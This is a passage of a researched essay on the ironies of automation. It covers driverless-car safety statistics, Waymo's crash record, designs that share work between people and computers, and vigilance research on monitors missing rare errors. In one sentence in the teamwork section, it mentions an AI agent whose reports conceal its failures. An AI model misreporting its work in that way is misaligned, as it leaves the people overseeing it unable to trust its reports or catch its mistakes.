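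A system can be "better than human" without being "near perfect", but the writers use both terms for this level as if they meant the same thing. In one of their own examples, a program predicted the rulings of the United States Supreme Court with 75 per cent accuracy, against 60 per cent for a group of legal experts. The program was therefore wrong in 25 of every 100 cases, and if the experts' mistakes were unrelated to the program's, they would have been right in about 15 of those 25. They might not have known which 15, but it would be premature to conclude that it doesn't matter whether anyone checks.

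A machine can also be nearly perfect and still be worse than people. A system that landed 9,999 of every 10,000 aircraft safely would be far more dangerous than today's airline pilots. Whether a machine is "better than human" depends on which humans it is compared with. The average driver's record includes people who were drunk, speeding or looking at their phones, so a car that only matches it drives worse than a sober person who is watching the road.

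It would be better to compare the machine alone with the machine and the monitor it would actually get, who may be bored and out of practice. Removing the monitor improves safety once the monitor causes more errors than they catch. Even a fairly ordinary machine could be safer without a nearly useless monitor, but an excellent machine might still be safer with one who is good at spotting a particular kind of mistake.

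### Why developers need monitors to get rid of monitors

Suppose a developer agrees to wait. He then has to show that the machine has reached the threshold, which is very difficult if failures are rare. If a car fails on average once in *N* miles, its chance of covering *n* miles without a failure is

(1 − 1/*N*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*n*/*N*)

To be 95 per cent confident that a car fails less than once every *N* miles, the developer needs a test distance *n* over which a car that fails once every *N* miles would have only a 5 per cent chance of avoiding failure. Setting that chance equal to 0.05 gives *n* = *N* × ln 20, or about 3*N*. Showing that a car fails less than once in 100 million miles therefore takes about 300 million miles without a failure.

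Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research institute RAND, applied this calculation to road deaths. The American death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven, so driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. By the same method, one death would raise the required distance to roughly 435 million miles.

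All this shows only that the car is no more deadly than human drivers. Showing that it causes 90 per cent fewer deaths, which is closer to what people mean by near perfect, would take ten times as many miles without a death, or 2.75 billion. Kalra and Paddock estimate that measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, assuming the car is about as deadly as human drivers, and their fleet would need 400 years to drive that far. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles without one could be enough to show that the car injures people no more often than human drivers do.

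In a 2025 discussion, the software researcher Derek Jones called the 400-year figure silly and asked why anyone should assume a fleet of only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), who studies software reliability, replied in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to justify putting a car on the road in large numbers in the first place. Jones's calculation assumes that someone has already given permission to do so.

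Strigini cautions that the calculation assumes the car and its surroundings don't change, though they usually do. Strictly speaking, an update to the driving software produces a different car, so the count starts again. The calculation also ignores what engineers knew before the test. Strigini prefers to ask how much a period of safe driving should raise their existing confidence in the car. This approach isn't much more reassuring, because strong safety claims are still hard to prove and depend heavily on that earlier confidence.

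Developers need test miles to reach full automation, and few people want an unproven car on the road without a human in it. Developers therefore put trained operators in the driver's seat. These operators do none of the driving but must be ready to take control, so the plan to eliminate the monitor-only role relies on it during testing. The job is probably hardest just before the company can eliminate it, when the car almost never fails. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian with such an operator at the wheel.

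Supervised miles are also weaker evidence than they look, because they show how the car and the operator perform together, while the developer wants to know how the car performs alone. If the operator grabs the wheel, engineers have to work out afterwards whether the car would have crashed without him. If he does so too often, some of the car's abilities remain untested.

A carmaker can collect miles much faster, and earn money while doing so, by selling the car and leaving the buyer to supervise it. Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road for the whole journey. Jones pointed out that Tesla had been selling over a million cars a year, though he didn't know how many miles they drove automatically. Even an exact figure would not show whether the cars could drive alone, because it would include miles on which the driver prevented a crash.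 Unlike a test operator, the buyer has had no special training to supervise the car.

### Waymo's driverless cars

Young and Stanton report that some pioneers of automated driving considered skipping the levels at which a driver might have to intervene. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. A passenger in the back can read or sleep without making the car less safe, so the company doesn't have to worry about customers becoming complacent or taking over too slowly.

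By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver in five American urban areas. Waymo reported in September that they had 82 per cent fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 per cent fewer causing serious injury or death. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives the rates of crashes causing injury as 0.67 per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers.

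The advantage is much larger in some kinds of crash than in others. The table uses Waymo's published figures for its first 220.6 million driverless miles, up to March 2026.

| Crashes causing injury | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 340 | 13 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 139 | 73 |
| Involving a single vehicle only | 60 | 2 |
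| With a pedestrian | 81 | 6 |
| With a cyclist | 56 | 9 |

Waymo made these comparisons itself, but it used crashes it must report to the federal safety regulator, and it publishes the data. The human figures come from the same areas, weighted toward the districts where Waymo drives most. They also include an estimate of injury crashes not reported to the police, which makes the human crash rate higher than police records alone would show. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo crashed less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people over about 50 million miles.

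The human drivers in Waymo's main comparison include drunk drivers and people in old cars. To address the objection about old cars, Waymo cites research with the reinsurance company Swiss Re that compared claims over 25 million driverless miles with insurance claims for newer cars. Waymo still had 90 per cent fewer claims for bodily injury. Old cars are therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but the research doesn't compare Waymo with drivers who are always sober and attentive.

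Fatal crashes are harder to compare, as Kalra and Paddock's calculation would suggest. Waymo has now driven about 275 million miles, their minimum if nobody dies. It publishes no separate comparison for fatal crashes because it considers that distance too short. Its record also combines several versions of the software. At the current rate of about 50 million miles a quarter, driving the 2.75 billion miles needed for a near-perfect record would take almost 14 years, starting from zero.

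The published comparison covers ordinary streets but not freeways, and Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped beforehand. So the evidence that the cars outperform people is strong only for a limited set of roads. Young and Stanton wrote in 2023 that driving without a human fallback was probably several decades away, a forecast that already looks too pessimistic for those roads.

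Waymo still uses remote staff, whom a car can contact in difficult or unusual situations for extra information about its surroundings. Unlike monitors, they don't have to notice the trouble themselves, because the car contacts them. But this arrangement doesn't help when the car's software misinterprets a situation and does not request help.

A car can be much safer than people on average and still make a mistake that an attentive person sitting in it could have caught. A crash on 8 May 2026 may be an example. According to Waymo's recall filing, as reported in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a police officer directing traffic at an intersection signalled a Waymo car to stop, which it did. Passing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit another vehicle. An attentive driver would probably have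 remembered the signal.

Waymo's cars have done worse on freeways. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned them from the state's freeways after they repeatedly entered active construction zones. The department called these operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Land Line, *California to Waymo*, 2026). Waymo had also stopped driving on freeways in its other markets. The company told the regulator that none of the closed-lane incidents in its recall filing had caused a collision or an injury, according to AutoSpies.

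Waymo responded by taking its cars off the freeways until they can cope with closed lanes. Putting a driver back behind the wheel for those trips would have recreated the job that Young and Stanton want to avoid, so in this respect the company follows their principle. But they also say the problems disappear only when automation can do the entire task in every situation with no human oversight, and Waymo doesn't wait for that. Its cars do all the driving on the roads the company thinks they can handle, and it adds more roads later.

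Waymo still uses human monitors before it lets its cars drive without them. In July 2026 it announced that it had begun driving a new model, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist on board so that it could check the technology first.

### The cost of waiting

While developers wait, human drivers continue to cause fatal crashes. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) presents a model for estimating how many deaths a delay would cause. The user enters assumptions, including how safe automated cars are at first, how quickly they improve and how fast people adopt them. The model then calculates road deaths each year with and without the cars.

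*Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios that RAND ran. In one, cars that are 10 per cent safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020 and are about 90 per cent safer by 2035. They save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the other, regulators keep the cars off the market until 2040, when they are almost perfect. Buyers then adopt them faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Early introduction saved more lives in the long run in every scenario and in the short run in most.

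Medical Xpress (2017) reported that an official at an association of state highway safety offices called the analysis "deeply speculative" and noted that there was no agreed way to compare automated cars with human drivers. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse had co-founded a company developing automated vehicles, and stated that he had no influence on the work. The basic logic doesn't depend on the exact totals, though, because a small improvement that starts 20 years earlier has 20 more years to save lives, and the cars may improve faster if they drive more.

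Young and Stanton accept that the argument has some statistical merit, but question whether such figures allow for the harm of turning drivers into monitors. Their doubt is relevant because Kalra and Groves modelled "highly automated vehicles", a term that in American usage also covers cars that may prompt the driver to take over. Users of the model supply the safety figure themselves, so the model includes the harm only if that figure reflects how well drivers actually supervise their cars, rather than what the technology could do with an ideal driver ready to help.

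A small error in estimating how many of the car's mistakes drivers will catch can reverse the result. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that over a certain distance ordinary drivers have 100 serious crashes, while a partly automated car makes 450 dangerous mistakes. If its driver catches 80 per cent of them, 90 crashes remain. The car is 10 per cent safer, so by Kalra and Groves' reasoning it should go on sale. But if drivers get used to the car and catch only 70 per cent, there are 135 crashes, 35 per cent more than with no automation. Better software might eventually make up for this, but until it does, an early launch causes additional deaths.

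Waiting also does less harm if drivers get other help in the meantime. Automatic emergency braking is the kind of narrow function that Young and Stanton allow. Waymo estimates that it prevents about half of all rear-end crashes, which are roughly a quarter of the total, so it would prevent about one crash in eight. That is worthwhile but much smaller than the reduction of about 80 per cent in injury crashes that Waymo claims for its own cars, so waiting would still allow many preventable injuries once a car that good is available.

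Kalra thought the right time to sell self-driving cars was probably somewhere between when they were slightly better than the average driver and when they were nearly perfect, rather than as soon as they beat the average. She worried that a public backlash after a crash could stop the whole industry. Strigini asks whether it is ethical to transfer risk between today's road users and future ones. A pedestrian killed by a mediocre car this year won't benefit from the better cars built with its data.

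Much of Young and Stanton's conflict with Kalra and Groves disappears if a car can drive unsupervised on some roads, because its owner can use it there without waiting for level 5 and no driver has to monitor it. Kalra and Groves' case for starting early is therefore stronger for a driverless taxi in Phoenix than for a private car whose owner must watch the road. Other industries can take this approach only if a machine can do some part of their work from start to finish without help.

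## The case for sharing the work between person and computer

Waymo's cars can do without a driver because they do all the driving on the roads they use. In many other jobs, no machine can do that much of the work alone, but a computer could still help the person who does it. Bainbridge discussed this possibility at the end of her paper, where she looked at how a computer could intervene in a person's decisions. An earlier paper had listed the ways a person could intervene in a computer's.

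She expected people to keep some of the work partly because automating every mode of operation can cost more than the product justifies. She also thought automation could make the difficult parts of a job harder by taking away the easy parts, which help keep the operator's mental picture of the plant up to date.

Operators who collaborate with automation and operators who only monitor it both have to make decisions in an emergency. Their work differs when everything is running normally, so the table compares the two roles under those conditions.

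| | Monitor-only role | Collaboration |
|---|---|---|
| Who forms the decision | The machine | The operator, for at least part of the task |
| Who acts | The machine | The operator, or whichever side has that part of the task |
| What the operator must know before trouble starts | What the process should be doing at each moment, although he isn't working on it | The state of his part of the process, which he knows from working on it |
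| Which skills he uses | Watching displays and keeping records | The skills he would need if the computer failed, at least for his part |
| How an error comes to light | He notices it, or an alarm sounds | His next step doesn't work, his answer differs from the computer's, or the computer catches his mistake |

In some collaborative designs, the computer only supplies information or advice. In others, it checks the person's work, handles a separate part of the task, or takes control and hands it back as the workload changes.

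### Information and advice

Bainbridge, drawing on a 1981 paper by D. A. Thompson, lists four kinds of advice an operator might want: what is causing a problem, which problem matters most, what he could do about it and how to do it. Each kind that the computer provides leaves the operator less to work out. If the cooling water in a plant runs low, for example, the computer might report that a pump has stopped and that this matters more than the other alarms. It might add that the operator could start the spare pump or reduce the load, and then list the valves to open.

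If the computer simply gives orders, the operator is only what Bainbridge called a transducer, a component that turns a signal into an action, and the computer could just as well operate a more reliable one. Even an operator who follows ordinary advice reacts more slowly than one who worked out the steps himself, coordinates his actions less well, and gets no practice in thinking about the plant.

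Designers can avoid some of this by improving what the operator sees and letting him draw the conclusions. For example, a screen might show only the readings he needs to start the plant. But a screen that is ideal for normal conditions can hide the start of abnormal ones, so Bainbridge wanted some kinds of information to stay visible at all times. She was also wary of a proposal to let the computer work out how the operator was thinking and change the display to match, because nobody knew how much this would confuse him.

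She also worried that a display could be too good, though she offered this as speculation. Research on memory suggested that people remember information better when they have had to work out what it means. An operator who takes in a well-designed screen at a glance will react quickly, but he may learn less about how the plant works, which he needs to know when something unfamiliar happens.

### One set of sensors, two designs

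Adaptive cruise control shows how the same equipment can either replace an operator or inform him. Its sensors measure the distance and speed of the car in front. Part of the case for it, as Young and Stanton explain, was the frequency of rear-end collisions, which suggests that drivers have trouble judging how fast they are approaching another car. What they need to judge is

time to collision = gap / closing speed

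Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second is 60 metres behind one travelling at 20. The gap closes at 10 metres per second, so the cars will collide in six seconds if neither driver does anything. The driver behind can see the gap, but the closing speed is harder to judge, especially for someone inexperienced.

In the usual design, the system uses these measurements to control the car's speed. The driver rests his feet and watches while the car slows, probably more smoothly than if he were braking. If the sensors miss the car in front, he has to notice that his own car isn't slowing, and then brake hard enough to lose 10 metres per second before the gap is gone. The deceleration he needs is the closing speed squared, divided by twice the remaining gap.

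| Time before he brakes | Remaining gap | Deceleration needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 40 metres | 1.25 m/s² |
| 4 seconds | 20 metres | 2.5 m/s² |
| 5 seconds | 10 metres | 5 m/s² |
| 5.5 seconds | 5 metres | 10 m/s² |

The last figure is about as hard as a car can brake on a dry road. The driver may also spend some of those seconds waiting to see whether the car will brake by itself, as it always has before, while a driver without cruise control would have no reason to wait.

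In the other design, the sensors measure the same things, but the car displays the time to collision or sounds a warning, and the driver keeps control of the pedals, so he never has to take over. If the sensors miss the car in front, he loses a useful aid, but he will probably still brake at about his usual moment because he has been braking for other cars throughout the journey. Young and Stanton argue that information of this kind can reduce a driver's workload without reducing his situation awareness. They cite the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, who holds that automating information gathering helps situation awareness more than automating the choice or execution of an action.

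However, if the driver is looking at his phone, the informing system can only warn him, while the controlling one will usually brake for him. Young and Stanton support their comparison with argument rather than a trial, so it isn't clear how many crashes each design would prevent. Drivers may also use the extra help to drive faster, as Stanton and Pinto warned in 2000 about displays that improve a driver's vision. Similarly, a driver who trusts a collision warning might follow the car in front more closely.

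### Machines that monitor people

A computer doesn't get bored, so it is better suited than a person to waiting for something that almost never happens. Designers can therefore reverse the usual arrangement and have the person do the work while the computer watches for mistakes. Bainbridge considered several ways to do this, including simple interlocks, which might stop a machine from starting while its guard is open, and software that tracks an operator's eyes to check that he is looking at all his instruments.

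She advised designers to check the effects of an operator's actions rather than the steps he takes, unless the steps must follow a fixed order. An experienced operator may have good reason to reach the right result in an unusual way, and software that flags his method will only hinder him.

A system in American fighter aircraft follows this advice closely. Pilots sometimes fly a sound aircraft into the ground, which the Air Force calls controlled flight into terrain. These accidents account for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* explains that they usually happen because a hard turn can make pilots lose consciousness or their sense of direction, or because pilots in combat may be overloaded or so focused on a target that they forget the ground.

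The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System pulls the aircraft up if it is about to hit the ground. Defence Blog reports that it runs in the background without pilot input, though the pilot can override it. The pilot flies the aircraft the rest of the time.

During development, which ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. By the calculation that Kalra and Paddock applied to driverless cars, this record gives 95 per cent confidence that the system fails in fewer than one recovery in about 550, as long as real emergencies resemble the tests. The Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in September 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that within four months the system had saved two pilots, one of whom was diving steeply to fire at a ground target. It also saved a trainee from an allied country who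 had passed out in a turn or other high-force manoeuvre. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes the trainee's later meeting with the engineers who had tested the system.

Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and Lockheed Martin counts 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Neither dates its count. Both organisations helped to develop the system, and their counts leave out the crashes it failed to prevent and the times it pulled up unnecessarily. The laboratory's claim that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these crashes needs data on both. But when a pilot was unconscious, it is clear even without a controlled experiment that he could not have pulled up by himself.

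Deciding when the system should step in is also unusually easy. A pilot and a computer might choose different tactics, but neither would choose to fly into a mountain, so Bainbridge's problem of whose judgement should prevail rarely comes up. The computer can also wait until the last moment to intervene, because a late recovery still prevents the crash. A hospital that wanted software to monitor its doctors would find this hard to copy. A wrong diagnosis has no sign as clear as approaching ground, and the software would often need to warn doctors long before anyone could be sure of the mistake.

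### Dividing the decision

Another way to share the work is to give the person and the computer separate parts. The paper that sorts the monitor's problems into capacity, attention, attitude and currency of skills recommends this and calls it *dynamic and complementary allocation of function*. "Complementary" means that the computer takes only the parts it does better, and the person keeps parts that hold their attention. "Dynamic" means that the two can pass some parts back and forth.

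Suppose a decision *D* consists of four smaller decisions, *d0*, *d1*, *d2* and *d3*, and the machine is better than the person only at *d3*. At a border, *D* might be whether to admit a traveller. The officer questions the traveller (*d0*), inspects the luggage (*d1*) and judges anything unusual about the case (*d2*), while a machine checks that the passport is genuine and belongs to the traveller (*d3*). The officer attends only to the first three. In the paper's strictest version of this arrangement, he can't change the machine's output on *d3*, and in many cases he wouldn't see it.

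When a judge uses a program to help decide whether a prisoner is likely to reoffend, she and the program both work on *d3*. If they disagree, she needs some way of deciding which of them is right. The border officer, by contrast, never has this problem, because he doesn't form an opinion about the passport. This removes Bainbridge's impossible task, but it also means he has no chance of catching the machine's mistakes.

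The machine therefore has to do its part reliably enough that nobody needs to monitor it. The paper recommends dividing decisions into small parts, since engineers are more likely to find a nearly perfect machine for a small task than for a large one. Keeping the officer busy does not make up for an unreliable machine. Research on complacency suggests that people check automation least when they have other work to do, so an officer busy with *d0*, *d1* and *d2* would be a poor monitor of *d3*.

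The paper's main example comes from New Zealand, where the Accident Compensation Corporation insures everyone against accidental injury. It receives about two million claims a year and accepts around 96 per cent of them. In 2018 it planned to let a program, built with data from 12 million earlier claims, accept the simple ones:

1. The program checks that the claim is complete.
2. It looks for words that match a known kind of accident, such as a fall or a rugby injury.
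3. A statistical model estimates the probability that the claim deserves acceptance. If this is high enough, the program accepts the claim.
4. If it isn't, a second model estimates how complex the claim is. The program accepts claims of low complexity and sends the rest to staff.

A claim that fails either of the first two checks also goes to staff. The program would accept a claim for stitching a cut but refer one for several severe injuries. Because it can't refuse anybody, its mistakes may cost the corporation money but never deprive an injured person of treatment. The corporation can therefore tolerate some errors without having someone check every acceptance.

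This is a clever way to lower the stakes, but it doesn't show that the program judges claims well. If staff accept 96 claims in 100, a program that accepted everything would agree with them 96 per cent of the time. The division also leaves staff with the incomplete, strange and serious claims, while new employees see fewer of the easy ones they might have learned on. This looks a lot like left-over allocation, except that the corporation considered how much harm a mistake would do as well as what it could automate.

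### Letting control change hands

A person's workload changes over a day, so a fixed division of tasks may give him too little to do in the morning and too much in the afternoon. *Adaptive allocation* means moving tasks between person and computer as conditions change. Bainbridge described a version that Chu and Rouse studied in 1979. When the operator was controlling by hand, the computer took over decisions as soon as he had one other task waiting. He had more attention to spare when an autopilot was on, so the computer then took over only once three tasks were waiting.

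The early results she reviewed show why no single rule works everywhere. Ephrath and Young found that people controlled a single process better by hand, but that overall performance in a complex cockpit simulator was better with an autopilot. Johannsen and Rouse asked pilots how much they planned. With an autopilot on, pilots reported less planning when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, presumably because the autopilot was handling them. They reported more planning when the aircraft had an emergency, perhaps because the autopilot freed them to think about it. The benefit of an autopilot therefore seems to depend on the kind of work as well as the amount.

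People don't necessarily hand over work when they most need to, either. Bainbridge quoted H. W. Sinaiko's observation, from a 1972 paper, that operators were willing to let a computer assign most tasks when there was little to do, but often overrode it when they were busy. This is understandable, since a busy operator has more to lose if the computer is wrong.

The paper on dynamic and complementary allocation cautions that passing a task back and forth, as it proposes, is safe only if person and machine do it about equally well. If the machine is much better, performance drops whenever the person takes his turn. Yet that is the situation in which operators become monitors. In those cases the person can take turns for practice when a mistake would do little harm, but his employer would be rash to switch control to him in the middle of a difficult operation just to even out the workload.

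A person and a computer can control a machine, such as a car, at the same time. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) debate whether this is better than passing control from one to the other.

### Why dividing the functions isn't enough

All these designs divide tasks between person and computer, but Dekker and Woods (2002) argue in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra* that a sound division is not enough. "MABA-MABA" stands for "men are better at, machines are better at", a nickname for lists like Fitts's. They think such lists cannot improve coordination between people and automation, because automation changes the work and forces people to adapt their skills and routines. They would rather designers ask how to make people and automation work well together.

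A list of this kind treats people and machines as interchangeable, so that a designer can replace one with the other without changing anything else. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, point out that this works only if the parts of a system don't interact and don't wear out. They cite a 1996 study by Cook and Woods of operating theatres with new equipment for monitoring patients on a heart-lung machine. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure, staff had to plug in and label each channel, set the sensors to zero and bring up a particular window before every operation. They came to think of the result as the normal screen, although it had to be set up each time. The setup was a new task, like monitoring, that no list of the old functions would have included.

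The criticism also applies to *d0* to *d3*. Suppose a border officer used to chat with travellers while he examined their passports, and sometimes noticed from their answers that something was wrong. Once a machine checks the passports, he loses that conversation and may get worse at *d0*, although nobody changed it. Dividing a decision is safest where its parts are separate. Headlights are a good candidate for automation, since switching them on tells a driver little that he needs for steering. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues therefore start the design process from the ways people and robots depend on each other.

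In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) call work that people coordinate with one another *joint activity*. It starts from what they call a Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to work towards shared goals and to let the others know before dropping out. Drivers have such an agreement, and one who is rushing a passenger to hospital may turn on his hazard lights to signal that he has stopped following it.

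Under this agreement, the participants also have to meet three requirements, which an air traffic controller and a landing-order program can illustrate:

- *Mutual predictability.* The controller has to know that the program won't change the order of two aircraft after she has given them instructions. The program also has to predict what she will do next.
- *Directability*, the ability to redirect each other's actions. If she wants an aircraft with a sick passenger to land first, she should be able to fix its place and have the program arrange the others around it.
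- *Common ground*, the knowledge and assumptions that they share. If a runway closes and only the controller knows, the program's next proposal will be useless, however well it calculates.

*How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) reduces the designer's task to meeting two needs. People must be able to see what the machine is doing and what it will do next, and to redirect it smoothly.

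Common ground takes effort even between people. During an army exercise that Klein, Woods and colleagues observed, an important event appeared on a large shared display. The commander and one of his staff both had this information in front of them, but the commander couldn't tell whether the other man had seen it, so he called him to make sure.

Machines that adapt to their users can make this harder. The more a system changes its behaviour to suit its operators, the less easily they can predict it, and the less willing they may be to adapt to it. Klein, Woods and colleagues wrote in 2004 that no existing or foreseeable machine could fully enter into a Basic Compact. People can now discuss goals with a language model in plain English, which removes one of the obstacles they had in mind. But an agent whose reports conceal its failures, as Mitchell and colleagues describe, breaks the compact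 at its most important point.

### Objections

Advice can produce automation bias even in a doctor who is fully engaged in the work. If a program has labelled a scan as healthy, she may dismiss a shadow that she would otherwise have investigated. Supporters of collaboration can reply that the computer should supply measurements instead of verdicts, as in the second cruise-control design. This helps, but a driver can also trust a false measurement. Mitchell and colleagues propose that people decide before looking at the machine's answer. That might help too, but according to the paper on dynamic and complementary allocation, it comes close to telling people not to use the program. Only experiments can settle how often people accept bad advice, and whether they improve or worsen the results of a program that is more accurate than they are.

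Sharing also creates work. Klein, Woods and colleagues point out that coordination involves sending signals, keeping track of what the other is doing and making oneself predictable, and that this effort continues even when coordination is going well. Handovers are especially demanding. Bainbridge cited evidence that people need time to move from monitoring to controlling even when they choose the moment themselves. A designer can reduce the number of handovers and make sure the operator always knows which tasks the computer has taken and how it is doing them. Otherwise, Bainbridge warned, the operator and computer will have the same troubles as a human team that hasn't settled who is responsible for what. For a short task, working alone may still be quicker.

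Some tasks, such as trading shares in fractions of a second, leave no time for a person to make part of each decision. A person might choose the strategy and the limits in advance, which is real work, but once trading starts they are only a monitor again. Collaboration therefore doesn't suit every job. Ground-collision avoidance can be fitted to an aircraft without dividing the pilot's decisions into parts, because the computer only needs to recognise a dangerous result. Where a computer can't do even that, the remaining options are to leave the task to a person or to automate all of it, as Young and Stanton would prefer anyway.

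Companies can also describe a job as collaboration when the person only approves what the computer has decided. A claims officer might open two hundred recommendations a day and press "accept" on nearly all of them. Although she formally makes every decision, in practice she is close to Bainbridge's transducer, and she may lose skills as a pilot does with an autopilot. Her freedom to disagree means little if she has thirty seconds for each claim and has to justify every refusal to follow the computer. Her employer could test whether she is making decisions by withholding the recommendations for a morning. An officer who had been making them would work more slowly but know how to proceed, while one who had only been approving them would have to learn the job first.

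## Whether people notice the errors of a system that is usually right

A claims officer who accepts nearly everything the computer recommends may be reading every claim and finding nothing wrong, or she may have stopped reading. If she accepts a wrong recommendation, her attention may have drifted after two hours at the screen. She may have decided, sensibly enough, that a program that was right the last five hundred times doesn't need checking every time. Or she may have read the claim carefully and not recognised the mistake.

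These causes call for different remedies. Researchers have studied all three, mostly with tasks much simpler than hers.

### Mackworth's clock

In the Second World War, British aircrews used radar to search for German submarines, and trained operators missed more of them the longer they watched. The psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying the problem in 1943, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*.

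Mackworth's test used a six-inch pointer that moved round a plain white surface, one step a second. Occasionally it jumped two steps, and the person watching had to report it. Shalev's *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking* gives the rate as 12 jumps in 20 minutes, and Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives it as about 12 in 30 minutes, so roughly one movement in 100 or 150 was a jump.

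In Mackworth's 1948 experiment, people missed about 16 per cent of the jumps in the first half-hour and between 26 and 28 per cent in each of the next three. Later experiments showed much the same pattern. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, reports that the decline in detection is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and that at least half of it happens in the first 15.

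Mackworth also tried ways of preventing the decline. People who took a half-hour break after the first half-hour recovered fully. In another version, people kept watch while waiting for instructions by telephone, and after an hour a caller encouraged them to try harder. They did worse overall while waiting, but improved sharply when the call came. The interruption may have helped more than the encouragement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a telephone call, a break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

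The clock test resembles a wartime radar watch fairly closely, but not a modern control room. It has one display, and the signal means nothing, lasts an instant and takes no knowledge to recognise. Experiments with more complex displays have had conflicting results. Jerison had people watch three displays at once, and they got worse from the first signal. Adams and his colleagues used 6 to 36 signal sources and found little or no decline over several hours, though people missed many signals throughout. So the half-hour figure is a poor guide to when a plant controller's attention will fade.

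### Inattention or a stricter standard

A person who reports fewer signals has not necessarily become less able to see them. She may only want to be surer before she reports one. Signal detection theory separates the two. *Sensitivity*, written *d*′, is how well she can tell a signal from a non-signal, and her *criterion* is how much evidence she needs before she says yes. Researchers calculate sensitivity from her hits (the share of signals she reports) and her false alarms (the share of non-signals she reports):

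*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose a person's hit rate falls from 84 to 74 per cent. This could happen in any of three ways, illustrated here with invented false-alarm rates.

| | Hits | False alarms per 1,000 non-signals | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of the watch | 84% | 10 | 3.3 |
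| Later, if she has a stricter criterion | 74% | 4 | 3.3 |
| Later, if she is less sensitive | 74% | 10 | 3.0 |
| Later, if she isn't watching 12 per cent of the time | 74% | 9 | 3.0 |

The last two rows are almost identical. An experimenter would need a very large number of trials to distinguish 9 false alarms in 1,000 from 10, so someone who daydreams for one minute in eight is hard to tell from someone whose eyesight has got slightly worse. Klein and Feltmate trace the argument over these explanations to 1963, when Broadbent and Gregory attributed the decline to a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a real loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate note that researchers have recently challenged the evidence for lost sensitivity, partly because false alarms are so rare in these studies and because people may stop attending.

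*Vigilance and Target Detection* concludes that the decline often comes from people requiring stronger evidence before they report a signal, perhaps because they learn during the session how rare signals are. On this reading, much of the decline is a reasonable response to experience, and people lose sensitivity only in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals or a rapid stream of events.

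### How rarity produces misses

A 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun, which Klein and Feltmate describe, varied how often a signal appeared. Every two seconds, people saw a row of six discs and had to say whether one was slightly larger than the others. One was larger on 2 to 36 per cent of trials, depending on the group. The more common the larger disc was, the more often people reported it, both when it was there and when it wasn't. People did not get worse at telling whether a disc was larger as the session went on, but they became slightly less willing to report one, especially when larger discs were rare.

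Even a perfectly rational observer would behave like this. If a share *p* of trials contains a target and she wants to make as few mistakes as possible in total, her best hit rate is

Φ(*d*′/2 − ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*]/*d*′)

where Φ gives the proportion of a normal curve below a value. With a *d*′ of 2, she should catch 76 per cent of targets when they appear on 36 per cent of trials, but only 17 per cent when they appear on 2 per cent. She sees equally well in both cases. When targets are rare, though, a doubtful disc is almost certainly an ordinary one, so she is usually right to say no.

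The result changes if a miss is worse than a false alarm. If a miss is 49 times as bad, the monitor should catch 84 per cent of the rare targets and raise a false alarm on about one harmless trial in six. An employer who wants few misses therefore has to accept many false alarms, and a monitor whose supervisor complains about each one will learn to raise fewer alarms.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner measured the effect in 2005 with images made to look like X-rays of luggage. Volunteers looked for tools among overlapping objects. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 per cent when a tenth did and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. This task is much closer to a real job than the one with the discs, though the volunteers were not professional screeners and a miss had no serious consequences.

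Fleck and Mitroff found in 2007 that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct their last answer. Many of the misses in this kind of test therefore seem to happen because people press "no" out of habit before they have finished looking. Someone who presses "approve" all day could make the same mistake.

### Automation that fails while the monitor is busy

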